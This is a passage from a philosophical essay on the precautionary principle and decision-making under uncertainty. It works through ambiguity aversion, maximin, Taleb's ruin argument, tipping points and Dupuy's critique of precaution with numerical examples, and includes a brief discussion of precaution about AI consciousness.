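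Ghirardato and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, separate the range of probabilities a person considers from her attitude to that range. They first identify which preferences between two options she keeps however both are blended with a third, and derive the set of probabilities from these. They attribute what remains in her choices to her attitude. They also give conditions under which a person behaves as if she had a fixed α. Even from a perfect measurement, the minister would learn only how cautious she is, not how cautious she should be when other people will bear the loss.

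The philosopher Lara Buchak's argument in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) could help. She thinks reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, even when they agree on all the probabilities. A student choosing between law school and a long shot at a career in music may reasonably choose either. But she argues that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitude to risk should presume they are as cautious as is reasonable. Since future people will live with the results of climate policy, Buchak concludes that governments should adopt very cautious policies, even at great cost.

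In Buchak's theory, a person starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability. If the chance of danger is 8 per cent, the technology is worth −90 + 0.92² × 100, or −5.36, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis gave it a value of 2. A minister with these weights would accept the technology only if the chance of danger were below about 5 per cent.

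Buchak's weights differ from α because they apply to known probabilities, but her principle about choosing for others carries over quite naturally. A minister could adopt the highest α that reasonable people hold. That choice would depend on Buchak's limits on what is reasonable. She thinks it overcautious, for example, to give up music when the chance of success is 98 per cent. An α of 1, which ignores the better end of the range, may well be unreasonable too.

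Buchak's theory suggests that precaution doesn't depend on missing probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. If that is right, Dupuy and Grinbaum are correct that precaution can still apply once a probability is assigned, but wrong that it then becomes the same calculation as before, because the minister with Buchak's weights uses the economist's figure of 8 per cent and still refuses.

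The philosopher Catriona McKinnon, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives a reason to put even more weight on the worst case. She compares the mistake of spending money on climate precautions that turn out to be unnecessary with the mistake of doing nothing and leaving later generations struggling to survive. If justice requires making the worst-off, including those not yet born, as well off as possible, people should risk wasting money.

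None of these arguments gives an exact figure for α, and scientists couldn't discover one. Choosing α is the kind of political decision that the European court left to the public authority in the Pfizer case. Scientists can supply the range, leaving ministers to defend the weight in parliament.

### When is maximin reasonable?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin as it is but restricts its use. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006) he adapts conditions from the American philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four:

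1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or such knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to the technology with a long record, which ends in disaster in 8 projects out of 100, because he requires that likelihoods be unknown. It is less clear how this requirement applies to partial knowledge. Suppose scientists know only that the chance of danger is below one in a thousand. They don't know the probability, but approval is worth at least 9.9 on average, so it would be strange to refuse. Gardiner can avoid refusal if he counts a reliable upper limit as knowledge. His principle then applies only where nobody has a useful limit, and maxmin expected utility can apply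 where somebody does.

How much decision-makers care about further gains depends on what the technology is for. They may hardly miss a new food colouring, but they will badly miss a treatment for dementia, and then the same danger no longer justifies maximin. The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a stricter reading, under which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. The minister's case does not qualify on this reading, because her loss of 90 and her gain of 10 are on one scale, so nine times the gain would offset the loss. Maximin is most convincing when such a scale makes no sense, for instance if the loss is the end of a people or its language.

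Deciding that an outcome is unacceptable is also a judgement of value. Maximin further requires that the minimum it guarantees be acceptable. If a ban on the treatment condemned thousands of patients, the minister would have no safe option. Critics of precaution have emphasised such cases, where both acting and not acting could lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Requiring outcomes to be realistic keeps the principle from applying to fanciful threats. According to Hopster, a philosopher who defends a precautionary principle for climate policy, everyone working on the subject seems to agree on this requirement, despite their other disagreements. But the requirement may bring probability back in, because calling a threat unrealistic seems to mean that it is very unlikely. The philosopher David Resnik denies this, arguing that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such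 as a known mechanism or an analogy with something that has already happened. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer in 1974 had such a mechanism before anyone could say how probable the damage was.

Resnik's answer is a good one for ozone. It is weaker when the arguments are thin, because an official must then judge how strong an analogy needs to be, and she probably can't do that without some rough idea of likelihood. That idea doesn't have to be a number, let alone one precise enough to calculate with.

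Gardiner supports his principle with examples, such as people buying insurance against disasters that would ruin them, though they expect to lose money on it. This example fits badly with his requirement about likelihoods, because insurers know how often houses burn down and set their premiums accordingly. Economists can explain the purchase without maximin, since a family that loses its only house suffers much more than a thousand times what it would suffer from losing a thousandth of its wealth. Climate change is a better example. Gardiner thinks that people who argue over climate precautions mostly accept his principle and disagree about whether its conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

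*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, rejects the idea of a single rule. It compares precaution to the work of navigators, who protect their ships through many different practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. The comparison suggests that precaution may be more like good seamanship than a formula. This is plausible as a description of careful people, but a law requiring this kind of skill from officials would leave judges with little to check.

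Dupuy and Grinbaum's example of self-organising nanotechnology shows how narrow Gardiner's principle is. Nobody could estimate the probability of a runaway process, and an unstoppable one would clearly be unacceptable. But many people cared a lot about the medicines and materials that engineers promised, and the dispute was about whether the danger was realistic.

### The argument from ruin

A different argument for precaution starts from repeated risk-taking. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three others apply the mathematics of "ruin", the point at which a gambler has lost everything and can no longer play. Under their strict definition of the principle, the proponents of an action that might cause ruin on a global scale must show with near-certainty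 that it is safe. For smaller dangers, they recommend ordinary risk management.

Their argument is that small risks add up. If each trial has a probability *p* of ruin, and the trials are independent, the probability of ruin within *n* trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each trial carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1 per cent after ten trials and about 63 per cent after a thousand. Taleb and colleagues mention a risk of one in ten thousand, which reaches 63 per cent after ten thousand trials. If the trials never stop, ruin is practically certain. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". This is close to Dupuy's own proposal, although he derives it from an argument about time rather than from arithmetic.

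The arithmetic depends on the trials being independent. Suppose instead that a technology has a one in a thousand chance of being inherently deadly, so that its first use is fatal, and is otherwise harmless. The first trial is as risky as before, but the total risk after a thousand trials is still 0.1 per cent, because a technology whose first use is not fatal is harmless.

Many cases lie in between. If a technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 0.2 per cent risk of ruin in each trial, the average risk on the first trial is again 0.1 per cent. Over a thousand trials the chance of ruin is about 43 per cent, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent however many trials there are. As with Ellsberg's unknown urn, the trials have a common cause, so each result gives some information about the next.

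Taleb and colleagues warn against treating survival as evidence of safety, which they compare to concluding that Russian roulette is safe because the last player lived. They are right about short records, since ten trials without disaster would lower the chance that the technology is the dangerous kind only from 50 to 49.5 per cent. But longer records do provide evidence of safety, and a thousand such trials would lower the chance to about 12 per cent.

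They use a similar argument themselves when they say that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, so the risk from each is practically zero. But only the inhabitants of a surviving planet can look back at such a record, and they would find the same one even if most planets like theirs had been destroyed.

The arithmetic also assumes that the risk stays the same and that people keep taking it. If engineers halved the risk after every trial, starting from 0.1 per cent, the total would never exceed 0.2 per cent. A government could also approve one trial and then stop. Taleb and colleagues reply that whatever made the first trial look reasonable will make the next one look reasonable too. This is a good objection to judging each risk separately, but it doesn't follow that the government must refuse every trial. It could limit the total risk to 1 per cent and stop after ten trials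 at 0.1 per cent each.

Their second argument does not depend on repeated exposure to a risk. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so a permanent loss is infinite. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero still gives an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this makes all risks of ruin equally bad. A minister could not prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin to a 50% chance. If refusing a technology also carried some tiny risk of ruin, she could not compare approval with refusal either.

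If the loss is enormous but finite, ordinary expected-value calculation works again. With ruin valued at −1,000,000 on the minister's scale, approval is better than a ban whenever the chance of ruin is below about one in 100,000. She would then need to know whether the chance is that low, which is the kind of question she was supposed to avoid by treating the loss as infinite.

Taleb and colleagues partly avoid the problem by sorting dangers according to how they spread, an approach they say "relies on probability theory without computing probabilities". They ask whether harm stays local or can travel through the whole system, and whether a single event can dominate the total. One person's wealth can dominate a total, for example, since one person may own more than the poorest two billion, but one person's weight can't, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. The precautionary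 principle applies when harm can spread everywhere and a single event can outweigh all the others.

By this test, they leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, since an accident does its damage in one region. They call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants. They dismiss the objection that they are not biologists by saying that an expert on roulette doesn't need to be a carpenter. But the ability to spread doesn't make a modified gene dangerous, and whether one would survive and do harm in wild plants is a question for biologists.

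Taleb and colleagues argue more convincingly that uncertainty about a model is itself a reason for more caution. Suppose a climate model predicts 3 degrees of warming, and 6 degrees would be ruinous. If the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance of passing 6 degrees is about 0.1 per cent. Someone who distrusts the model might double the standard deviation, which raises the chance to nearly 7 per cent. The argument holds if doubt widens the forecast without moving its centre, but a sceptic who thinks that models exaggerate warming would also lower the centre.

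### Where the limits come from

The minister's range of 0 to 30 per cent needs justification as much as the economist's 8 per cent does. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices, as Savage's derives a single probability, so the range is no better founded for being wider. If one adviser puts the upper limit at 9 per cent and another at 11, the minister's decision depends on which of them she believes.

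A public authority can at least base its range on scientists' estimates rather than its own choices. Since the European Commission wants minority views heard, an official could collect an estimate from every credible scientist and use the highest and lowest as her limits. She would still have to decide who is credible, and one alarmed expert could determine the policy. An α below 1 reduces that expert's influence but doesn't remove it.

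Dupuy would probably say that the experts' estimates are groundless too, because no one can put even an upper limit on the probability of an unprecedented event. But if nobody can exclude any probability, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and maxmin expected utility becomes maximin rather than leading back to Savage. In the weighted version, approval is then worth 10 − 100α, so the minister refuses once α, the weight she gives the worst case, exceeds 10 per cent. These rules make her more cautious the less she knows, which is much the same as what Jonas wanted when he told people to concentrate on the worst case.

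How far experts can set limits depends partly on where uncertainty comes from. Luján and Todt (2011), in *Precaution*, found three views of its source among interpreters of the precautionary principle. Some see uncertainty as a temporary shortage of data, which is the view Dupuy attributes to the principle as a whole. Others think it is built into scientific methods, because the choice of model can decide the result, and they would change how scientists assess risk. A stricter group, mostly environmentalists, thinks it comes from the technology itself, which may be too complex for anyone to control. Dupuy's idea of objective uncertainty is closest to this last view, so his complaint that the principle treats uncertainty as a gap in knowledge does not apply to everyone who defends precaution.

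The strict group has its own way of doing without probabilities. In the debate over REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, some of its members argued that regulators should ban substances based on properties such as how long they persist and whether they build up in living things. A regulator can test how long a chemical persists without knowing how likely it is to cause harm. These members also wanted companies to look for safer alternatives instead of spending years measuring toxicity.

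Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, its weighted version and maximin all require the decision-maker to list the possible outcomes before finding the worst. Dupuy doubts that anyone can write such a list for a catastrophe that has never happened.

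## Unprecedented events and unsuspected dangers

Dupuy doubts such lists because he thinks the uncertainty about new catastrophes is objective, meaning that it would remain however much research scientists did. If it came only from unfinished research, they could add outcomes to the list as they went along. He begins his defence of objective uncertainty with the example of a die.

Dupuy calls the uncertainty about a throw of a die objective, although he admits that it "would vanish for an infinite observer". A die obeys the laws of mechanics, so a being who could calculate without limit would know in advance how it will land. What people know can change at any moment, but no research will ever give them infinite powers of calculation, so Dupuy does not think they are uncertain only because they know too little. He considers new catastrophes objectively uncertain too, but he does not treat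 them as a matter of chance like dice, because each is a singular event.

But people can know a probability even when they can't remove the uncertainty. A gambler who can't predict the throw of a die still knows that a six has one chance in six. Dupuy therefore needs a further argument to show that nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is.

### Events that happen only once

Dupuy argues that a singular event offers no frequencies to count. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, reply that people judge the chances of single events all the time. Any event is unique if described in enough detail. An insurer has never seen a fire in a particular old house with its own wiring and owner, but she ignores most of these details and compares the house with other old houses.

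She could not do this for a danger unlike any other, though she might still have evidence about its parts. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American physicists asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Nothing like that had happened before, but they knew enough about nitrogen to calculate how fast such a fire would gain and lose energy, and they concluded that it would die out.

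Dupuy sometimes accepts estimates of this kind himself. In the essay with the die example, he cites the astronomer Martin Rees's forecast that humankind has at best an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. This is a subjective probability for a singular event, and Dupuy uses it to show how serious the situation is.

Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les évènements extrêmes*, treats floods, cyclones, volcanic eruptions and financial bubbles as random events with a "fractal" distribution. Very large events are rare under such a distribution, but much more likely than under a normal curve. This treatment is hard to reconcile with his claim that the catastrophes ahead are not random. It also suggests that the chance of an event larger than any on record can be estimated by extending the pattern found in smaller ones.

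Suppose a river's worst flood each year is always at least 1 metre high, and the chance that it exceeds *x* metres is 1/*x*ᵃ. If *a* is 2, the chance of a flood of more than 10 metres is 1 in 100 each year. If *a* is 3, it is 1 in 1,000. Ten years of records could easily fit either value, so hydrologists could estimate the chance of such a flood only roughly. They would still have good reason to reject an estimate of 1 in 3 or 1 in a billion.

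Some degrees of belief are worth much less than this. Suppose an adviser knows nothing about a technology and divides his belief equally among the possibilities. If he lists "safe" and "dangerous", he gets a 50 per cent chance of danger. If he then splits "dangerous" into "poisonous" and "able to spread", the chance rises to 67 per cent, though he has learned nothing new. His number depends only on how he worded the list.

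A probability can also be worthless because it leaves out something important. An engineer who gives each of two cooling pumps a 1 in 100 chance of failing may multiply the two and conclude that both will fail together once in 10,000 cases. If both pumps depend on a cable that fails once in 500 cases, the danger is at least twenty times as great as he thinks, even though overlooking the cable may have been his only mistake. Dupuy's distrust of probabilities is most convincing here, because the less experience people have of a danger, the more causes they may have overlooked.

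Forecasts of catastrophes are also hard to check. Every day's weather is unique, but a forecaster who often announces a 70 per cent chance of rain can count how often it rained on those days. Nobody can build a record like that for the end of civilisation. A forecaster's success with smaller events is some evidence that she judges well, but it may not carry over to catastrophes.

An estimate doesn't have to be precise to be useful. The minister in the earlier examples should prefer a ban to immediate approval whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. If her advisers' estimates range from 20 to 60 per cent, she should still prefer the ban, because every estimate is above 10 per cent.

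The amount of evidence that bears on the event therefore matters most. A lack of precedents usually means less evidence, but not always much less. Climate scientists have never seen people warm the planet by 4 degrees, but they know a lot about carbon dioxide and past climates. Dupuy and Grinbaum's example of self-organising nanotechnology supports Dupuy better, because nobody had the machines, their parts or anything closely comparable to study.

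### Near a tipping point

Dupuy and Grinbaum find another source of objective uncertainty in the tipping points of complex systems such as the climate. A tipping point is a feature of the system itself, which can jump into a completely different state even if scientists measured its starting conditions perfectly. Dupuy and Grinbaum distinguish this from chaos, in which a tiny error in measuring the starting conditions grows into a large error in the forecast.

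They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is useless far from an ecosystem's tipping point, since everyone knows in advance that nothing bad will happen. Close to the tipping point, the analysis becomes "meaningless", and people must stay out of the critical area "at any cost". They attribute this to the structure of ecosystems rather than to a temporary shortage of knowledge. But their explanation also depends on a lack of knowledge, because they say that no one can rule out a catastrophe if the system is "not fully specified or fully known". If ecologists knew where the tipping point was, people could stop before reaching it.

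Suppose ecologists don't know exactly how much fertiliser can wash into a lake from nearby farms before its clear water suddenly turns murky. They are sure that the lake can take 50 tonnes a year and will turn by 100, and they think the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere in between. Each tonne earns the farmers €1,000. A murky lake would cost the region €200,000, or €40,000 if few people use it.

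| Fertiliser per year | Chance that the lake turns | Average result if the loss is €200,000 | Average result if the loss is €40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 0% | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| 60 tonnes | 20% | €20,000 | €52,000 |
| 75 tonnes | 50% | −€25,000 | €55,000 |
| 100 tonnes | 100% | −€100,000 | €60,000 |

With the larger loss, the farmers should stop at 50 tonnes, although the ecologists' average guess for the tipping point is 75. Cost-benefit analysis gives them this safety margin because nobody knows exactly where the tipping point is. If the ecologists could locate it, the farmers could go right up to it and earn €75,000 on average, so they should be willing to pay up to €25,000 to find out.

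By the same calculation, the farmers should sacrifice the lake if the loss is the smaller one. Dupuy and Grinbaum would presumably object, but their advice to stay away no matter what applies only "if one of course wants to avoid the crisis". The calculation is meant to work out how much people should give up to avoid it. The advice is sound if the loss is enormous, as it might be for the climate, but it doesn't follow from the existence of a tipping point.

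The "planetary boundaries" that Johan Rockström and other environmental scientists proposed in 2009 are a real example of such a margin. They thought dangerous climate change might begin anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, and they put the boundary at 350. In practice, this is close to what Dupuy and Grinbaum recommend.

The margin depends on a reliable lower limit, and a delay can make that limit hard to find. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote a report for the Pentagon on abrupt climate change, which warned that a disaster "could start tomorrow and we would not know for another five years". If the lake responded five years late, clear water today would show only that the lake could take the load of five years ago. Farmers who added 5 tonnes every year could be 25 tonnes past the tipping point before they noticed anything, so they would need a much larger margin.

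Dupuy overgeneralizes when he claims that the alarm sounds only when it is too late. A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuates more widely. In 2011 the American ecologist Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues reported a test of this in a lake to which they had gradually added predatory fish over three years. They found warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But they knew which change to expect and could compare the lake with a neighboring one they had left unaltered. Someone watching an unfamiliar system may not know what to measure.

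### The observer inside the system

Dupuy and Grinbaum also appeal to a theorem by the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer. They say it shows that a society cannot know with certainty the state of an environment it influences, or predict its complete future states with certainty.

What Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved is that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains him. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or by chance. The idea behind it is that whatever the observer has found out must show up in his own state, for instance in his memory. If R(*s*) is the state of the observer when the whole system is in state *s*, then he cannot distinguish two states *s* and *s*′ of the whole whenever

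R(*s*) = R(*s*′)

The theorem guarantees at least one pair of states that the observer cannot tell apart. For classical systems, Mayburov (2008) explains in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* that this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. The whole therefore has more possible states than the observer does, so some of them must look the same to him.

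Imagine a notebook with a single box, in a room with a single lamp. The owner ticks the box when the lamp is on. The room, including the notebook, has four possible states, since the box can be ticked or blank and the lamp can be on or off, but the notebook has only two. A tick looks the same whether the lamp is on or has just burned out, so nobody could distinguish all four states from the notebook alone. But a careful owner's ticks may be right 99 times out of 100, and he can know this from experience. He can then estimate well how likely the lamp is to be on, even though he cannot distinguish every state of the room.

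The theorem therefore doesn't rule out rough probabilities. It applies to anyone inside the system being studied, so if it did, it would also rule out the estimates of weather forecasters, who live in the atmosphere, and of insurers, who live in the cities whose burglaries they count. Dupuy and Grinbaum limit their claims to certainty and complete states, but a minister doesn't need certainty or knowledge of a complete state to decide about a technology.

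For the theorem to support a stronger conclusion, the states a society cannot tell apart would have to include both safe and catastrophic ones, and Breuer's proof doesn't show that they do. Breuer (1996) explains in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* that, in quantum mechanics, a measuring device cannot determine whether the joint state of itself and the object has "interference terms", a sign that several alternatives are still combined. This matters for the foundations of physics, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a lake will turn murky.

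Some physicists also question whether the theorem applies to what people observe. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) objects that Breuer builds observation into the theory's formal language, as though a person's report of what they saw were simply a physical state. If that step is doubtful for a physicist in a laboratory, it is more doubtful for a whole society, whose knowledge is scattered among people who disagree.

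Dupuy has a simpler argument about the limits of predicting a system from inside it. Nobody can predict today what people will first discover next year, because predicting it would mean discovering it today. Similarly, if investors knew that a financial bubble would burst on Friday, they would sell and it would burst before Friday. He is right that nobody can successfully announce the date, but publishing a probability need not make it wrong. Investors could all agree that the bubble has a 2 per cent chance of bursting each week and still hold their shares, provided that prices rose fast enough to compensate for the risk.

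### Not knowing that one does not know

Dupuy's most ambitious argument is that the precautionary principle undermines itself. It depends on an axiom of epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. If K*p* means that someone knows *p*, and ¬ means "not", the axiom is:

¬K*p* → K¬K*p*

In logic, negative introspection is the principle that if I do not know *p*, then I know that I do not know it. A traveller who doesn't know when the last train leaves normally satisfies this principle, since she is aware that she doesn't know.

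The axiom fails for dangers that nobody suspects. A builder who worked with asbestos in 1880 did not know that it causes lung disease. According to the axiom, he must have known that he didn't know this, but he had probably never considered the question. The axiom also fails for people who are confidently wrong. A chemist in 1960 might have been sure that refrigerator gases could not harm the atmosphere. Because this was false, he did not know it, but he was unaware that he didn't.

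Dupuy argues from here in four steps:

1. The precautionary principle applies when there is uncertainty about a danger.
2. It takes for granted that the people applying it know they are uncertain.
3. For new dangers, whether there is uncertainty may itself be uncertain.
4. They then cannot know whether the conditions for applying the principle are met, and if they apply the principle to itself, it invalidates itself.

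Dupuy is right that the axiom of negative introspection doesn't accurately describe people. He is less fair to logicians, many of whom agree. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded modern epistemic logic, rejected the axiom. Economists have relied on it more heavily, and in 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that economists' standard models of information cannot represent a person who is unaware of something.

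But the legal texts don't depend on the axiom. The Rio Declaration and the Barnier law bar officials from using a lack of certainty as an excuse for delay. An official who offers that excuse has already admitted that she is uncertain, and she would have no reason to offer it if she had never suspected the danger. The European Commission's version requires reasonable grounds for concern, which she can look for in published studies. She can find that three laboratories have reported harm to bees without knowing how much she doesn't know.

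Dupuy ridicules this kind of requirement in his 2010 essay. He writes that it is not proven that God is not a bloodthirsty tiger, so someone who takes precautions against everything unproven should take the tiger seriously. Officials therefore ask scientists to vouch for the danger first, but then, he says, the danger is proven and precaution has turned back into prevention. He leaves out cases where there is substantial evidence of a danger, but less than prevention requires. In the Pfizer case, the judges had decades of research on resistant bacteria in farm animals but no proof of the link to human disease.

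The requirement gives no protection against dangers nobody suspects, which is a serious drawback. Manufacturers had sold the ozone-destroying gases for decades before 1974, and until that year an official looking for grounds for concern would have found none.

Dupuy compares such ignorance to the blind spot in the eye, which people don't notice because the brain covers it up. But people can discover that they have a blind spot by closing one eye and moving a dot sideways until it disappears, even though they can't see what is in it. Officials can similarly know that some dangers have escaped them. They can introduce a new chemical slowly, monitor its effects, or refuse it if it would persist for centuries, without first guessing what harm it might do. A regulator who distrusted persistent chemicals might have limited the refrigerator gases before anyone thought of ozone, but would also have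 held back many harmless substances.

Enlightened doomsaying has more trouble with unsuspected dangers than precaution does. A doomsayer has to announce a catastrophe to prevent it, and Dupuy and Grinbaum insist that how people describe the future helps to determine it. But nobody in 1950 could have described the loss of the ozone layer. The doomsayer also needs a reason to announce one catastrophe and leave out another.

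Dupuy could reply that people can expect to be surprised without knowing by what. He borrows an illustration from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, in which a sailor crosses a body of water in thick fog without knowing whether it is a pond, a lake or an ocean. The longer he sails without sighting land, the larger the water probably is and the further away he should expect the shore to be. He therefore thinks he is furthest from land just before it appears. Dupuy says the same of the 2008 financial crisis, which surprised nearly everyone even though people should have expected a surprise.

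A warning that something will go wrong somewhere is a good reason for banks to hold reserves and for engineers to leave room for error. But people can't work out from it what to prevent, and a regulator can take the same general measures under the precautionary principle.

In the same essay, Dupuy writes that the principle's original sin was to base the need for a new kind of prudence on what people know about a danger rather than on the size of the stakes. Basing it on the stakes would make his argument about negative introspection much less important, but it would not help with unsuspected dangers, because people have to suspect a danger before they can see how much is at stake.

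A similar argument appears in the debate over AI consciousness. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, considers a precautionary principle under which people must protect an AI system once the probability that it can suffer passes some threshold. He objects that any estimate of this probability has a wide margin of error. If the threshold were 5 per cent and experts could only put the probability between 1 and 20 per cent, nobody could be confident that the principle applied.

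He finds the same problem in proposals to stop building any AI system that might be conscious. Such a ban needs a line between systems that are certainly not conscious and systems whose consciousness is uncertain. Some experts confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others don't, so they disagree even about how uncertain the question is.

McClelland's difficulty is milder than Dupuy's, since everyone in McClelland's debate already suspects the danger. His argument works best against rules that switch on all at once. If the measures increase gradually with the probability, a small error will make a developer somewhat too careful or too careless, but it won't move her from no protection to full protection. Judges also apply vague standards such as "reasonable doubt" every day without agreeing on a percentage.

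He proposes replacing the question with one that researchers can make progress on. He compares it to asking whether sharks experience colour. They don't, whether or not they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. He suggests asking whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious, and not building systems that have them. The answer to this is also uncertain, but he expects ordinary research to make it less so. The suggestion resembles regulating chemicals by how long they persist. He admits that the ban could mean giving up advanced AI if it turned out to need such states.

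### When learning increases doubt

Dupuy and Grinbaum also object to the assumption that research will reduce uncertainty. They write that people who learn more sometimes discover hidden complexities and realise that they had less control than they thought. Such an increase in uncertainty would be "inconceivable", they argue, if uncertainty were epistemic.

In fact an ordinary medical-style test can produce one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new material is dangerous. A test detects 90 per cent of dangerous materials but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones. If the result is positive, the chance of danger is:

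(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

Statisticians can measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when someone is sure of the answer and largest when the chances are even. Before the test, the variance was 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. After a positive result, it is about 0.13, thirteen times as much. The scientists' uncertainty is epistemic both before and after the test, yet learning the result has made them much less sure whether the material is safe.

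What cannot happen in this framework is that they *expect* the test to make them less certain on average. A negative result, which has a probability of about 94 per cent, lowers the chance of danger to about 0.1 per cent and the variance to about 0.001. The average over both results is:

0.0585 × 0.130 + 0.9415 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0086

This is a little below the original 0.0099. The same is true of any test, provided that people revise their probabilities consistently.

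More doubt can also lead to a better decision. If the minister's technology had a 1 per cent chance of danger, immediate approval would be worth €9 billion on average. After a positive test, approval would be worth about −€5.4 billion, so she should prefer a ban. Before she knows the result, the test would be worth about €0.3 billion because it might stop her from approving the technology when a ban would be better.

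Dupuy and Grinbaum could reply that they meant a different kind of hidden complexity. The scientists with the test knew from the start that the material was either safe or dangerous. People who discover a complexity often find a possibility they had not considered, and Savage's theory has no rule for adding one.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose scientists are 95 per cent confident in their model of the atmosphere and leave 5 per cent for whatever they may have missed. They then observe something that had a 1 in 1,000 chance under the model and a 1 in 5 chance under "something else". Their confidence in the model should fall to about 9 per cent. A single observation can therefore destroy most of their confidence in a model, as the ozone hole over Antarctica did for some chemists in 1985. But the 1 in 5 is invented, because nobody can work out how likely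 an observation is under a possibility that nobody has described.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed another remedy in 2013. When people discover a new possibility, they should assign it some probability and keep the relative odds of the old ones. If a regulator thought a material was harmless with 80 per cent probability and toxic with 20 per cent, and then learned that it might also spread on its own, she could give the new danger 10 per cent and reduce the others to 72 and 18 per cent. She can use the rule to calculate the reduced probabilities, but she still has to choose the 10 per cent.

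## Knowing about a catastrophe without believing in it

Dupuy's third charge is that supporters of precaution blame inaction on uncertainty, when the real obstacle is that people can't believe the worst will happen. He thinks a regulator who has thought of a new danger, given it a probability and worked out that she ought to act will probably still do nothing. In the essay with the die example, he calls uncertainty "at most an alibi". He is more cautious when he writes with Grinbaum. They count uncertainty as an obstacle too, but think disbelief matters at least as much.

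Dupuy's example is the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he was surprised by how easily something so dreadful could become real. Dupuy thinks people generally see catastrophes as impossible until they happen. Successful prevention doesn't change this, because a disaster that never happens still seems impossible and the effort to prevent it seems wasted. He also claims that before anyone proposed precaution, governments simply waited for catastrophes rather than trying to prevent them.

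### Two meanings of belief

In standard epistemic logic, whoever knows something also believes it. If K*p* again stands for knowing *p*, and B*p* for believing it, the rule is:

K*p* → B*p*

Dupuy and Grinbaum reject the rule that anyone who knows something also believes it, writing that "one can know that P, but still not believe in P". But believing *in* something is not quite the same as believing that it is true. They use "beliefs" for convictions on which people act, and in his 2013 article Dupuy complains that people fail to turn their knowledge into beliefs of this kind. A smoker may sincerely tell her doctor that cigarettes will probably kill her, yet plan her life as if they won't. A logician would say that she believes what she told her doctor. Dupuy would disagree, but they can both be right because they use the word "believe" differently.

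The American philosopher Tamar Gendler has described the opposite case, in which a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon is sure that it will hold but trembles anyway. Dupuy's officials accept that there is a danger but show no fear. Most people have experienced this kind of split between what they accept and how they react, and explaining it doesn't require a new logic.

If "belief" means whatever makes people act, as in Dupuy's definition, then everyone who fails to act lacks it, and his claim is true by definition. He needs some sign of disbelief other than inaction. For example, a mayor who opposes flood defences but has quietly sold her house by the river evidently believes in the flood, while one who has just bought a house there may not.

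Knowledge also requires truth. If people later prevent a catastrophe, nobody could have known that it would happen, only that it would happen unless people changed course. Even this is hard to reconcile with Dupuy's second charge, since he denies that anyone can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. The third charge is strongest for climate change, where scientists have a lot of evidence. It is weak for the self-organising nanotechnology that Dupuy and Grinbaum discuss, because in 2005 nobody knew that a disaster was coming, so people who did not believe in one were not ignoring anything they knew.

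### The flood and the volcano

Dupuy and Grinbaum's evidence from real disasters consists of two quotations. The first comes from Sharma's *Communication strategies for floods risk reduction in Yamuna river-bed squatters*, a short paper on floods in India, where damage had kept rising despite timely forecasts. As they quote it, Sharma blames a "distinct attitude of indifference towards the warnings". But they have cut several sentences from the middle of the passage. In the full passage, Sharma blames warnings that came at the wrong time, were hard to understand and contained too little information to base a decision on. As a result, people lost faith in them and became indifferent.

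Sharma wrote about families living in huts on the bed of the river Yamuna in Delhi. Officials received a forecast about two days before a flood, but a policeman walking through the settlement told the families only that the water would rise and that they should make arrangements. He didn't tell them when it would rise, how far or for how long. The river had passed its danger mark 27 times in 35 years, so they heard much the same warning almost every year.

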